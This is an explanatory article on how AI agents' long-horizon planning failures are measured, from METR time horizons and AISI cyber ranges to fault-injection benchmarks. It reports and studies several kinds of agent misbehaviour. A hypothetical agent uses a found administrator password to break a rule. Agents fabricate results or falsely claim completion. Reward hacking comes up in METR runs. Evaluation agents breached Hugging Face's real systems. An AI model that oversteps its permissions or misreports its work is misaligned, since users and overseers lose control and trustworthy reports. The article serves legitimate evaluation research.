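# Long-horizon planning failures in AI agents: how they are measured and what they mean for cyber and autonomy risk

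## What does it mean for an agent to lose its plan?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task is done or something stops it. Agents write software, do research on the web and probe computer networks for weaknesses. A long-horizon planning failure occurs when an agent can carry out each step of a long task but doesn't complete the task. Usually the agent has lost track of its progress, or something went wrong and it didn't find another approach.

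Researchers study how agents lose their plans partly because half-finished work is often useless, and partly for safety. Breaking into a company's network can take dozens of steps that depend on each other, and so would most of what people fear from an AI system acting without supervision. As long as agents got lost in tasks of that length, this failure limited the harm they could do, though nobody designed it to. How much it still limits them is an empirical question, and the answer changed considerably during 2026.

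### The loop and its limits

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) describes the usual setup for agents that attack networks in security exercises. The model writes a command, a person or a second program runs it on a computer with access to the network, and the output is added to the text the model reads before writing the next command. The agent loses any fact that is neither in that text nor in a file it can open.

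The scaffold is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, runs the model's commands, and controls what the model can read. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls it the harness and reports that the scaffold, not the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete.

An early example comes from penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weak points. Deng, Liu and colleagues noticed that language models lost the context of a test as it went on, and built *PentestGPT* (2023) to address this. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) describes three modules in the system. The first keeps a task tree, an external record of what the agent has tried, what it has found and what it should explore next. The second turns the next task into commands, and the third compresses long tool output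 before returning it to the first. The tree helped, and PentestGPT beat simpler set-ups. In long sessions, though, PentestGPT still lost context, relied too heavily on recent events and invented commands.

The context window is the amount of text a model can attend to at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The token budget is a separate limit on the total a model may read and write during one attempt, which can come to many windows' worth. In network tests in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, used a budget of 100 million tokens, and The Decoder reported that performance kept rising all the way to that limit. So some agents that seem to have lost the plan may just have run out of budget. An agent cut off at step 20 gets the same score as one that wandered off task at that step. AISI plots steps completed against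 tokens used, which at least shows whether more tokens were still leading to progress.

People also use "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably, but Chen and colleagues distinguish them. The horizon is the number of dependent decisions or actions a task requires, though evaluators often measure it by the time a skilled person would need. Context length is a property of the model. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and refers to whether information available now will still be available many steps later or in a later session.

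An AI system can have a long context window, long-term memory or the ability to finish long tasks without having the other two. A scaffold that summarises earlier work can get a model with a short context window through a very long task, though a summary may drop something important. A model with a very large context window may retain nothing between sessions. A chatbot that stores its user's preferences has long-term memory but may never have been given a long task. The ability to read a million tokens is therefore weak evidence of how long a task a model can finish.

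### Goal, plan and state

The goal is the end state somebody asked for, ideally with a way to check whether it has been reached. The plan is the agent's current set of steps for getting there, with some order to them. State tracking means keeping a correct record of what the agent has done, what it knows and what remains. An obstacle is anything that makes the current plan fail, such as a broken tool, a wrong assumption or a blocked route. Recovery means reaching the original goal after an obstacle without breaking the rules.

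An agent has lost its plan when its next action no longer follows from the goal and the true state of the work. Changing the plan is not a failure, and good agents do it constantly. Chen and colleagues use "coherence" for the opposite condition, in which actions across many steps stay consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and how to reach it.

### A database move that goes wrong

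Suppose a company asks an agent to move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The company tells it not to change the old database or use the administrator's account. The agent inspects both databases and finds that they store dates in different formats. It writes a plan in a notes file. It will export the records in forty batches of 1,000, run each batch through the company's conversion tool, and load the result into the new database. After the last batch, it will compare the two databases and write a report.

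The first twelve batches go through. On the thirteenth, the conversion tool returns an error because the team that maintained it has withdrawn it. The error blocks the plan, but the goal is unchanged. The new database holds 12,000 records, and 28,000 still have to be moved.

An agent that recovers reads the error, checks whether the tool is available elsewhere, and writes a short script to convert the dates itself. It tests the script against the twelve batches the old tool had already converted, then resumes at record 12,001. An agent that fixed the date problem but restarted from record 1 would create 12,000 duplicates, so recovery requires state tracking as well as a working script.

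An agent may also keep rerunning a failing tool, perhaps with a different option each time, until its budget runs out. Each attempt looks reasonable on its own, since tools do sometimes fail briefly and recover, but the agent never treats the earlier failures as evidence when deciding whether to try again.

Goal drift, a gradual move away from the assigned goal, is harder to spot. The agent looks into why the tool disappeared, finds bugs in its old source code and starts to fix them. Sixty actions later it is working, possibly well, on a program that nobody asked for.

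In a false completion, the agent reports that the move has succeeded when 28,000 records have not moved. This need not involve deception. If the scaffold has compressed the history to "batches converted and loaded", the model's context no longer shows whether twelve batches were loaded or forty.

Finally, the agent might find the administrator's password in a configuration file, log in, reinstall the tool and finish the job, with all 40,000 records arriving. This is not recovery, because the agent breaks a rule, but its planning is rather good. It remembers the goal, understands the obstacle and finds a way around it. That planning makes the violation possible, so better planning does not by itself make an agent safer.

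(An agent could also stop and tell the company that the tool has gone. The records have not moved, so that is not recovery either. Most managers would still prefer it to everything except recovery.)

A test that only counts records in the new database would pass both the recovered run and the rule-breaking run. It would fail the repeating, drifting and falsely reporting agents without distinguishing between them. Chen and colleagues find the same problem across the research they survey, where a single pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as the task gets longer and researchers have responded by scoring the steps along the way.

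An agent can lose its place when its context window fills up, even if all its tools remain available. If each batch adds 4,000 tokens of output and the window holds 100,000, the history fills the window by batch 25, and the scaffold has to cut or summarise it. If this removes a line recording that batch 7 had fifteen rejected records, the final comparison will be fifteen records short, and nothing in the model's context will explain why.

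### Tests of skills and tests of whole operations

Security evaluators use several kinds of test, and this kind of failure can occur in only some of them. An atomic task tests one skill in isolation, such as finding the flaw in a given program. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model averaged 100% on atomic tasks in network attack and 52% on those in evasion. These scores are weak evidence about planning, because an atomic task requires hardly any.

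In a capture-the-flag exercise, contestants exploit a weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves they solved the puzzle. Some puzzles take several steps, but they normally end when contestants obtain the flag.

A scenario requires the agent to combine many dependent steps to reach one objective. Evaluators often run scenarios on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for attack and defence exercises. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. AISI began tracking these abilities in 2023 and, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, has made its tests progressively harder to keep pace with the models. By April 2026 it was reporting on both capture-the-flag exercises and multi-step attack simulations.

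### The International AI Safety Report of February 2026

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, said research suggested that autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". In the report's examples, systems executed irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors unless a human intervened.

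Later results have made the February sentence out of date as a general statement about what the strongest agents can do. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated network with stronger security controls in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A narrower claim about fully hardened targets had more support in the autumn. In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack such targets.

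The sentence became outdated quickly, partly because its evidence was already old. Bengio and colleagues cite four sources for the three failures. The PentestGPT paper, from 2023, concerns models several generations back. The other three, all from 2025, are Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a developer's report on its own tests), a paper by Happe and Cito on language models in penetration testing, and a paper by Singer and colleagues. Singer and colleagues' paper, one of the main studies, tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could not evaluate some of the strongest systems of the period, OpenAI's reasoning models and GPT-5, because safeguards in the company's public interface prevented them from executing attacks.

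Some of that evidence was not about planning. Singer and colleagues found agents wasting effort on irrelevant tasks, as well as "context bloat", the buildup of old output in the text a model has to read. But they also found agents choosing a sensible task and then executing it incorrectly. A wrong command is a failure of skill that better state tracking would not have fixed.

Bengio and colleagues noted that most evaluations test isolated skills rather than a full attack from start to finish, and that strength in one contest may not carry over to another. One AI system placed in the top 3% at picoCTF 2025, a capture-the-flag contest at high-school level, but solved nothing at PlaidCTF, a professional one. They also warned that evaluators may understate what a model can do if their elicitation, the effort to draw out its best performance, is poor. Outside groups had reportedly used scaffolds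 to reveal more cyber capability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

They also stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an attack from end to end in the real world. In the nearest case, disclosed by an AI developer in November 2025, an attacker had used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decision points. Elsewhere, humans still broke operations into manageable pieces and stepped in when the AI made errors. The statement predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) assesses that incident.

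## How is the length of task an agent can complete measured?

Most evaluators measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. Counting an agent's actions doesn't work well, since one model may write a program in a single step while another takes thirty steps to write the same one.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, developed the best-known measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

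### METR's method

METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must be self-contained, have a result that a program can check, and be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is a better example of a long task, because whoever is doing it has to remember what they have already tried.

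METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n completion times), which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They report that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

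METR first tries the model on a smaller, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold that suits it. The agent then attempts each task in six independent runs, with a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards, reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, and check that the agent had enough tokens.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the passes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, the equation is:

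ln[ p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ] = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the log-odds of success. A higher α raises the chance of success on every task, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. To find the horizon for a success rate q, set p(t) equal to q and solve for t:

t_q = 2^[ (α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β ]

At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is about 1.39, which makes the horizon shorter.

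Here is an example with invented data. A model attempts five tasks, six times each.

| Human time | Successes in six runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 6 | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 5 | 87% |
| 64 minutes | 3 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 1 | 13% |
| 1,024 minutes | 0 | 2% |

The best fit has α of about 5.81 and β of about 0.97. The 50% horizon is 2^(5.81/0.97), or about 64 minutes. The 80% horizon is 2^((5.81 − 1.39)/0.97), or about 24 minutes. Real models can show a similar gap. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, as roughly 55 and 20 minutes.

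A model's results can vary widely among tasks of similar length, even though the fitted curve is smooth. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same consistency across the whole dataset. When a model attempted a task several times, all its runs ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent draws from the fitted curve.

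This is a clue about planning failure. If agents failed long tasks mainly through occasional lapses, repeated runs of one task ought to come out mixed more often than they do. Much seems to depend on what a particular task contains. (A task that reliably makes an agent lose its place would also produce six failures out of six, so the clue is a weak one.)

### Time Horizon 1.1

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*, using a larger set of tasks. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

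| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The 2019 figure for the new tasks borrows the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest.)

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. But the last row covers a short period and few models, and part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. With the new tasks, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and therefore produce a slightly different trend.

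METR also found it hard to time people on enough long tasks. It had human times for six of the 14 long tasks in the old set, but for only five of the 31 in the new one. The other 26 have estimated times, so the part of the scale that matters most for the strongest models depends largely on judgements of how long a task would take.

### Running out of long tasks

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the leading 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the figure literally, because the task set had few very long tasks, the times for many of those were guesses, and the benchmark was nearing saturation, the point at which the best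 models pass almost every task.

Saturation makes the intervals so wide because the data contain few or no failures to show where the curve falls. If the model in the invented example had passed all six runs of all five tasks, a horizon of a week would fit the data about as well as a horizon of a year. A few failures on the longest tasks would let the fit produce an estimate, but one or two runs could change it a lot.

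METR ran into this problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart on 8 May 2026. It estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five of its 228 tasks were that long. The same day, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Because of limits in the tasks rather than the model, METR could not tell from the data whether the model could handle a long day's work or a full week's.

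METR had been trying to build longer tasks since at least the start of the year, and on 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

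The models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a week on work that a program can check is therefore weak evidence that a model could carry out a week of research by itself.

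### The cyber version

AISI uses the same approach for hacking skills, with stricter settings. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% horizon as its headline figure and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. With these settings, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate is not comparable with METR's figures in hours, because the success rate, tasks and budget all differ.

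Growth rates are easier to compare. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also calculated an 80% doubling time from METR's software results over roughly the same period and got 4.2 months. The agreement is reassuring, but the two sets of results aren't fully independent, because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity and both organisations tested models from many of the same companies.

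Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above AISI's trend. They also completed the longest tasks in AISI's set, so it could not measure their upper limit. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

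AISI acknowledges that, with the limit, its results understate what the models can do. It keeps the limit so that results stay comparable over time, and because by the spring of 2026 the strongest models succeeded so often without it that AISI couldn't calculate a cyber horizon for them. AISI said it couldn't yet tell whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

These tasks test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) in self-contained set-ups, which is a bigger limitation for anyone worried about whole attacks. AISI tests whole operations on its cyber ranges, but it had only two ranges when it made these estimates and left them out of the calculation.

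### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Everything above depends on the human times, and there are good reasons to doubt them. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires start a task without knowing the project. A new employee or a freelancer could do one of its two-hour tasks in two hours, but someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points to an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out the people who struggled and gave up. Accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

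The doubling time changes much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because doubling every human time would double every model's horizon and leave the growth rate the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, the newest models' estimated horizons would be too low, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

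Even if measured perfectly, the time a task takes a human may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and plotted it against human time. Difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold improvements.

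They still conclude that human time is a strong predictor of difficulty across METR's software tasks overall. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. This is strong support for the measure on these tasks. They add that the relationship may not hold for tasks longer than the current ones, which take up to about 30 hours.

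The case for this method is weaker outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies it to other activities, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR reports similar exponential trends at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian note that, for tasks that involved understanding video, METR found only a low correlation between how long a task takes humans and whether agents succeed at it.

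Some critics think the software results are themselves misleading. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, points out that only 14 tasks then covered the range of lengths that separated the leading models, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models on heavily. METR's larger task set eased the shortage of tasks for a few months, but it didn't address companies training on similar tasks, whether or not they do so with METR's chart in mind.

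*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios should be treated with caution because Naam inferred the horizons for these models from a separate index that combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR measurements. But the direction of the difference is consistent with METR's own findings that its agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people, rather than a scoring program, judged the work as a whole.

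Evaluators still use human time because, according to AISI, it is a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. They can time people on a task before any model has attempted it, and outsiders can understand the result without knowing anything about the test. A score like "passes 71% of tasks" is hard to interpret without seeing the tasks. Human time also puts models released years apart on a common scale, from those that managed a few seconds of human work to those that manage a day or more.

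The steady growth is also a finding in its own right. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to calculate the horizons, so nothing in the method forces the horizons to rise steadily over time. Forecasters and governments mostly want to know how fast the horizon is growing, and that result holds up best under reanalysis.

### What a pass or a fail leaves out

The time horizon counts each run only as a pass or a fail, which limits its use for studying planning failure. That score doesn't show whether a failed agent lost track of its goal or lacked a skill, or whether a successful one recovered from an obstacle or never met one.

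The shape of the curve doesn't reveal the cause either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and describes the logistic curve as a convenient form that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down. The paper also fits an exponential decay, the pattern that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time would produce. The two approaches rank the models in much the same way. If both curves fit the data about equally well, the fit can't be used to determine which assumption is right.

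The horizon still partly reflects how well an agent recovers from mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake and corrects it within a run still passes, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes, so better recovery lengthens the horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. A model would probably have to recover from many errors to finish a task that takes a person a week.

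But that is an inference from the length of the task, which doesn't show how often the agent hit an obstacle or how it responded. To find that out, researchers have to read the record of each run, or break something on purpose and watch what the agent does.

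## What do agents do when an obstacle is put in their way?

Engineers have long used fault injection, which means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. To do this with an AI agent, researchers put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer passes most calls through unchanged, but at a chosen point it returns an error, removes a tool or alters a result.

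The researcher runs each task twice, once with the fault and once without. The fault-free run shows whether the agent can do the task. The task must still be solvable another way when the fault is present, or a failure would not show whether the agent can recover. The researcher then scores how the run ended.

### Working out a recovery rate

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks when there is no fault, and 52 of those 80 when there is one. Its recovery rate is 52/80, or 65%. The rate leaves out the other 20 tasks because the agent couldn't solve them even without the fault, so failing them isn't a failure to recover. Including them would lower the rate to 52%.

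Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, write the same calculation as a formula. For each task i, Cᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds without the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and Fᵢ records the result with the fault in the same way:

recovery rate = Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

Two small open models attempted business tasks such as renewing a subscription. In some runs, the payment went through but the agent received a connection error instead of a confirmation. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of runs without this fault, and recovered from it in 46.7% of the cases where they had shown they could do the task. When agents simply repeated the failed call, they caused a duplicate action, such as charging the customer twice, in 53% of trials. An agent that restarts a database move from record 1 makes much the same mistake.

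Agents' results also vary between runs, so the agent in the example might have failed some of its 28 lost tasks on a second attempt even without a fault. Suppose it repeats the 80 tasks without the fault and solves 72. The fault then accounts for about 20 of the losses, and the rate becomes 52/72, or 72%.

With real agents the correction can be larger. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. When one tool call timed out, 60% of runs matched a fault-free run, so the timeout had very little effect. When a tool was reported missing, the figure fell to 40%.

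Now suppose the researcher doesn't check that another route exists, and 20 of the 80 tasks depend on a tool with no substitute. A perfect agent could then score only 60/80, or 75%. The agent in the example recovered in 52 of the 60 tasks where recovery was possible, or 87%, but the researcher would report 52/80, or 65%. In the 20 impossible tasks, an agent can score only by fooling the checker or breaking a rule, and one that stops and explains the problem gets the same zero as one that makes up an answer.

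### Functions that stop working

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, August 2025) presents a test with 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions, which are small programs the agent can call to get information. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions, so there is always a second route. For example, one question asks for the ID numbers and salaries of the employees who report to Shelley. The agent can call a single function that returns the answer, or it can use one function to look up Shelley's employee number and another to list everyone who reports to that number.

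The functions have meaningless names, so an agent can't guess what they do or rely on code it saw in training. It has to search for suitable functions and read their documentation. In the fault condition, the first suitable function the agent tries always fails. The agent then gets an explicit error message that the function is unavailable and that it should try a different one.

| Model | Correct without the fault | Correct with the fault | Relative drop |
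| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest both with and without the fault, but GPT-4o kept a larger share of its fault-free score. Larger Llama and Qwen models generally answered more questions correctly but weren't noticeably better at coping with the fault.

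The agents mostly failed because they didn't find the alternative. In 53–66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the right functions never appeared in the agent's search results. Once an agent had found them, combining several was no harder than using one, and Llama 3.3 did better when the alternative needed several (49.5% against 30.0%). Wang and colleagues also ran a version without the search, listing the functions in the prompt. The fault reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy only slightly when the list held just the three relevant functions, but with 81 functions listed, its accuracy under the fault fell below 40%.

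So this benchmark tests search at least as much as planning. An agent may correctly decide to look for another route and still fail because it writes poor search queries. The models are also old now, and Wang and colleagues left out a detailed study of reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) because of cost.

The finding about size has some newer support. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, October 2026) compared the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of the open model gpt-oss. Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. Most of the faults were permanent, which makes this a harsh test.

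### Another route, or none

Wang and colleagues also gave agents only irrelevant functions, so no solution existed. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily. Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying and often used up its turns.

Giving up is sometimes the right choice, but a test with only solvable tasks can't measure whether an agent gives up at the right time. An agent that never stops would look excellent on such a test, but on a real job it would waste its budget on impossible requests, invent a result, or look for a route its user never meant to allow. An agent that stops at the first error would be safe but nearly useless.

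*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested both abilities, using 300 cases with a broken tool and 400 unsolvable ones. In a broken-tool case, the model reads the record of a half-finished task in which an important tool has just returned an error. The list of available tools includes a substitute. The model chooses its next action, and the evaluators note whether it switches to the substitute, tries the broken tool again, does something else or refuses to continue.

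The unsolvable cases come from 100 ordinary tasks, each altered in four ways: adding contradictory requirements, leaving out necessary information, removing a necessary tool, or making an image unavailable. The correct response is to refuse. The table gives results for six of the 12 models.

| Model | Switched to the substitute | Refused: contradiction | Refused: missing information | Refused: missing tool | Refused: missing image |
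| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 78% | 72% | 11% | 7% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

Finding a substitute tool and recognising an unsolvable task are separate abilities. GPT-4o switched tools far less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it refused more often in all four kinds of unsolvable case. Qwen3-VL-235B was among the best at switching, but it refused only 7% of the tasks whose necessary tool was missing. All six models did reasonably well with contradictions, which are visible in the instructions, but had more trouble noticing that something was absent.

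In these tests, the model chooses one action or writes a whole plan, and nobody carries it out to the end. The broken-tool cases are also much easier than searching through thousands of functions, because a substitute is already on the list. A model that retries a broken tool isn't necessarily wrong, since many faults clear up after a few seconds.

There is some evidence that pushing an agent towards one of these abilities can damage the other. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, sent agents a message when they tried to finish with work still undone. One version neutrally offered another turn. The other listed the missing steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any of them remained blocked. With GPT-4o mini, the second message lowered the success rate from 66% to 57%. In 20 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded with the neutral message and failed with the advice, and in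 every one the obstacle was a rate limit, a temporary refusal by a service that has received too many requests. The limit lasted one or five seconds. The agents reported truthfully that they hadn't finished, when they only had to wait. (Gupta warns that another part of the message may have caused this.)

### Faults without an error message

The faults described so far all produce a visible sign of failure. Agents do much worse when a tool returns a wrong answer in the correct format.

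In *When Tools Fail* (June 2026), Zhu, Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of fault using some of the strongest models then available. They worked out every valid route through each task in advance, and where no alternative existed, they counted a sensible stop as a success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when there was no fault, 49% when a tool gave a temporary error, 27% when the error was permanent, and about 6% when the tool silently returned bad data.

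Warning agents in the prompt that tools might fail helped considerably. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 76% of tasks with a temporary error and 25–28% with bad data. GPT-5.5's average over the four kinds of fault rose from 31% to 44%. This suggests that agents fail to recover in some cases because they don't suspect a fault, which a sentence or two of instruction can partly correct. Kraishan gave two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 a similar instruction, to check each result briefly, and found no effect. The tasks and wording differ too much to explain why the results differ.

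Kraishan also measured separately whether agents noticed a fault and what they did next. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91% of trials, and a plausible wrong value in 59%. The 59% overstates how well agents detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 27% of trials where the tool had worked properly. Kraishan changed numbers by 20–60%, and an altered number may look fine to an agent that has nothing to compare it with.

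Reasoning models noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10 points more often. Both kinds recovered at about the same rate. The comparison covers only three pairs of models, so it doesn't settle much about reasoning models in general. It does show that an agent can change what it does after a fault without having understood the fault.

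Kraishan's data also show a milder form of the tendency to rerun a failing tool until the budget is gone. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12–22% of trials, depending on the fault. They nearly always changed something between calls, and repeated an identical call three times in under 2% of trials.

### Honest failures and invented answers

An agent that misses a fault may confidently report a false result. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford measured how often this happens in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026). They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files and databases and injected nine types of fault, for 2,100 runs in all. They classified each final answer as correct, a fabrication (wrong or unsupported values stated as fact) or an honest failure.

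| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

The success rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 differ by only five points. But when they failed, Claude Haiku made up an answer about half the time, and DeepSeek about one time in six. That difference would matter more than the gap in success rates to anyone who has to act on the answers.

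The type of fault mattered even more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents fabricated in 38% of runs. In one case an agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. When the system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15% of runs and reported the failure honestly in 78%. Kaynar and colleagues then changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when it returned misleading partial data, and in 16% when it returned a plain statement that the data were unavailable.

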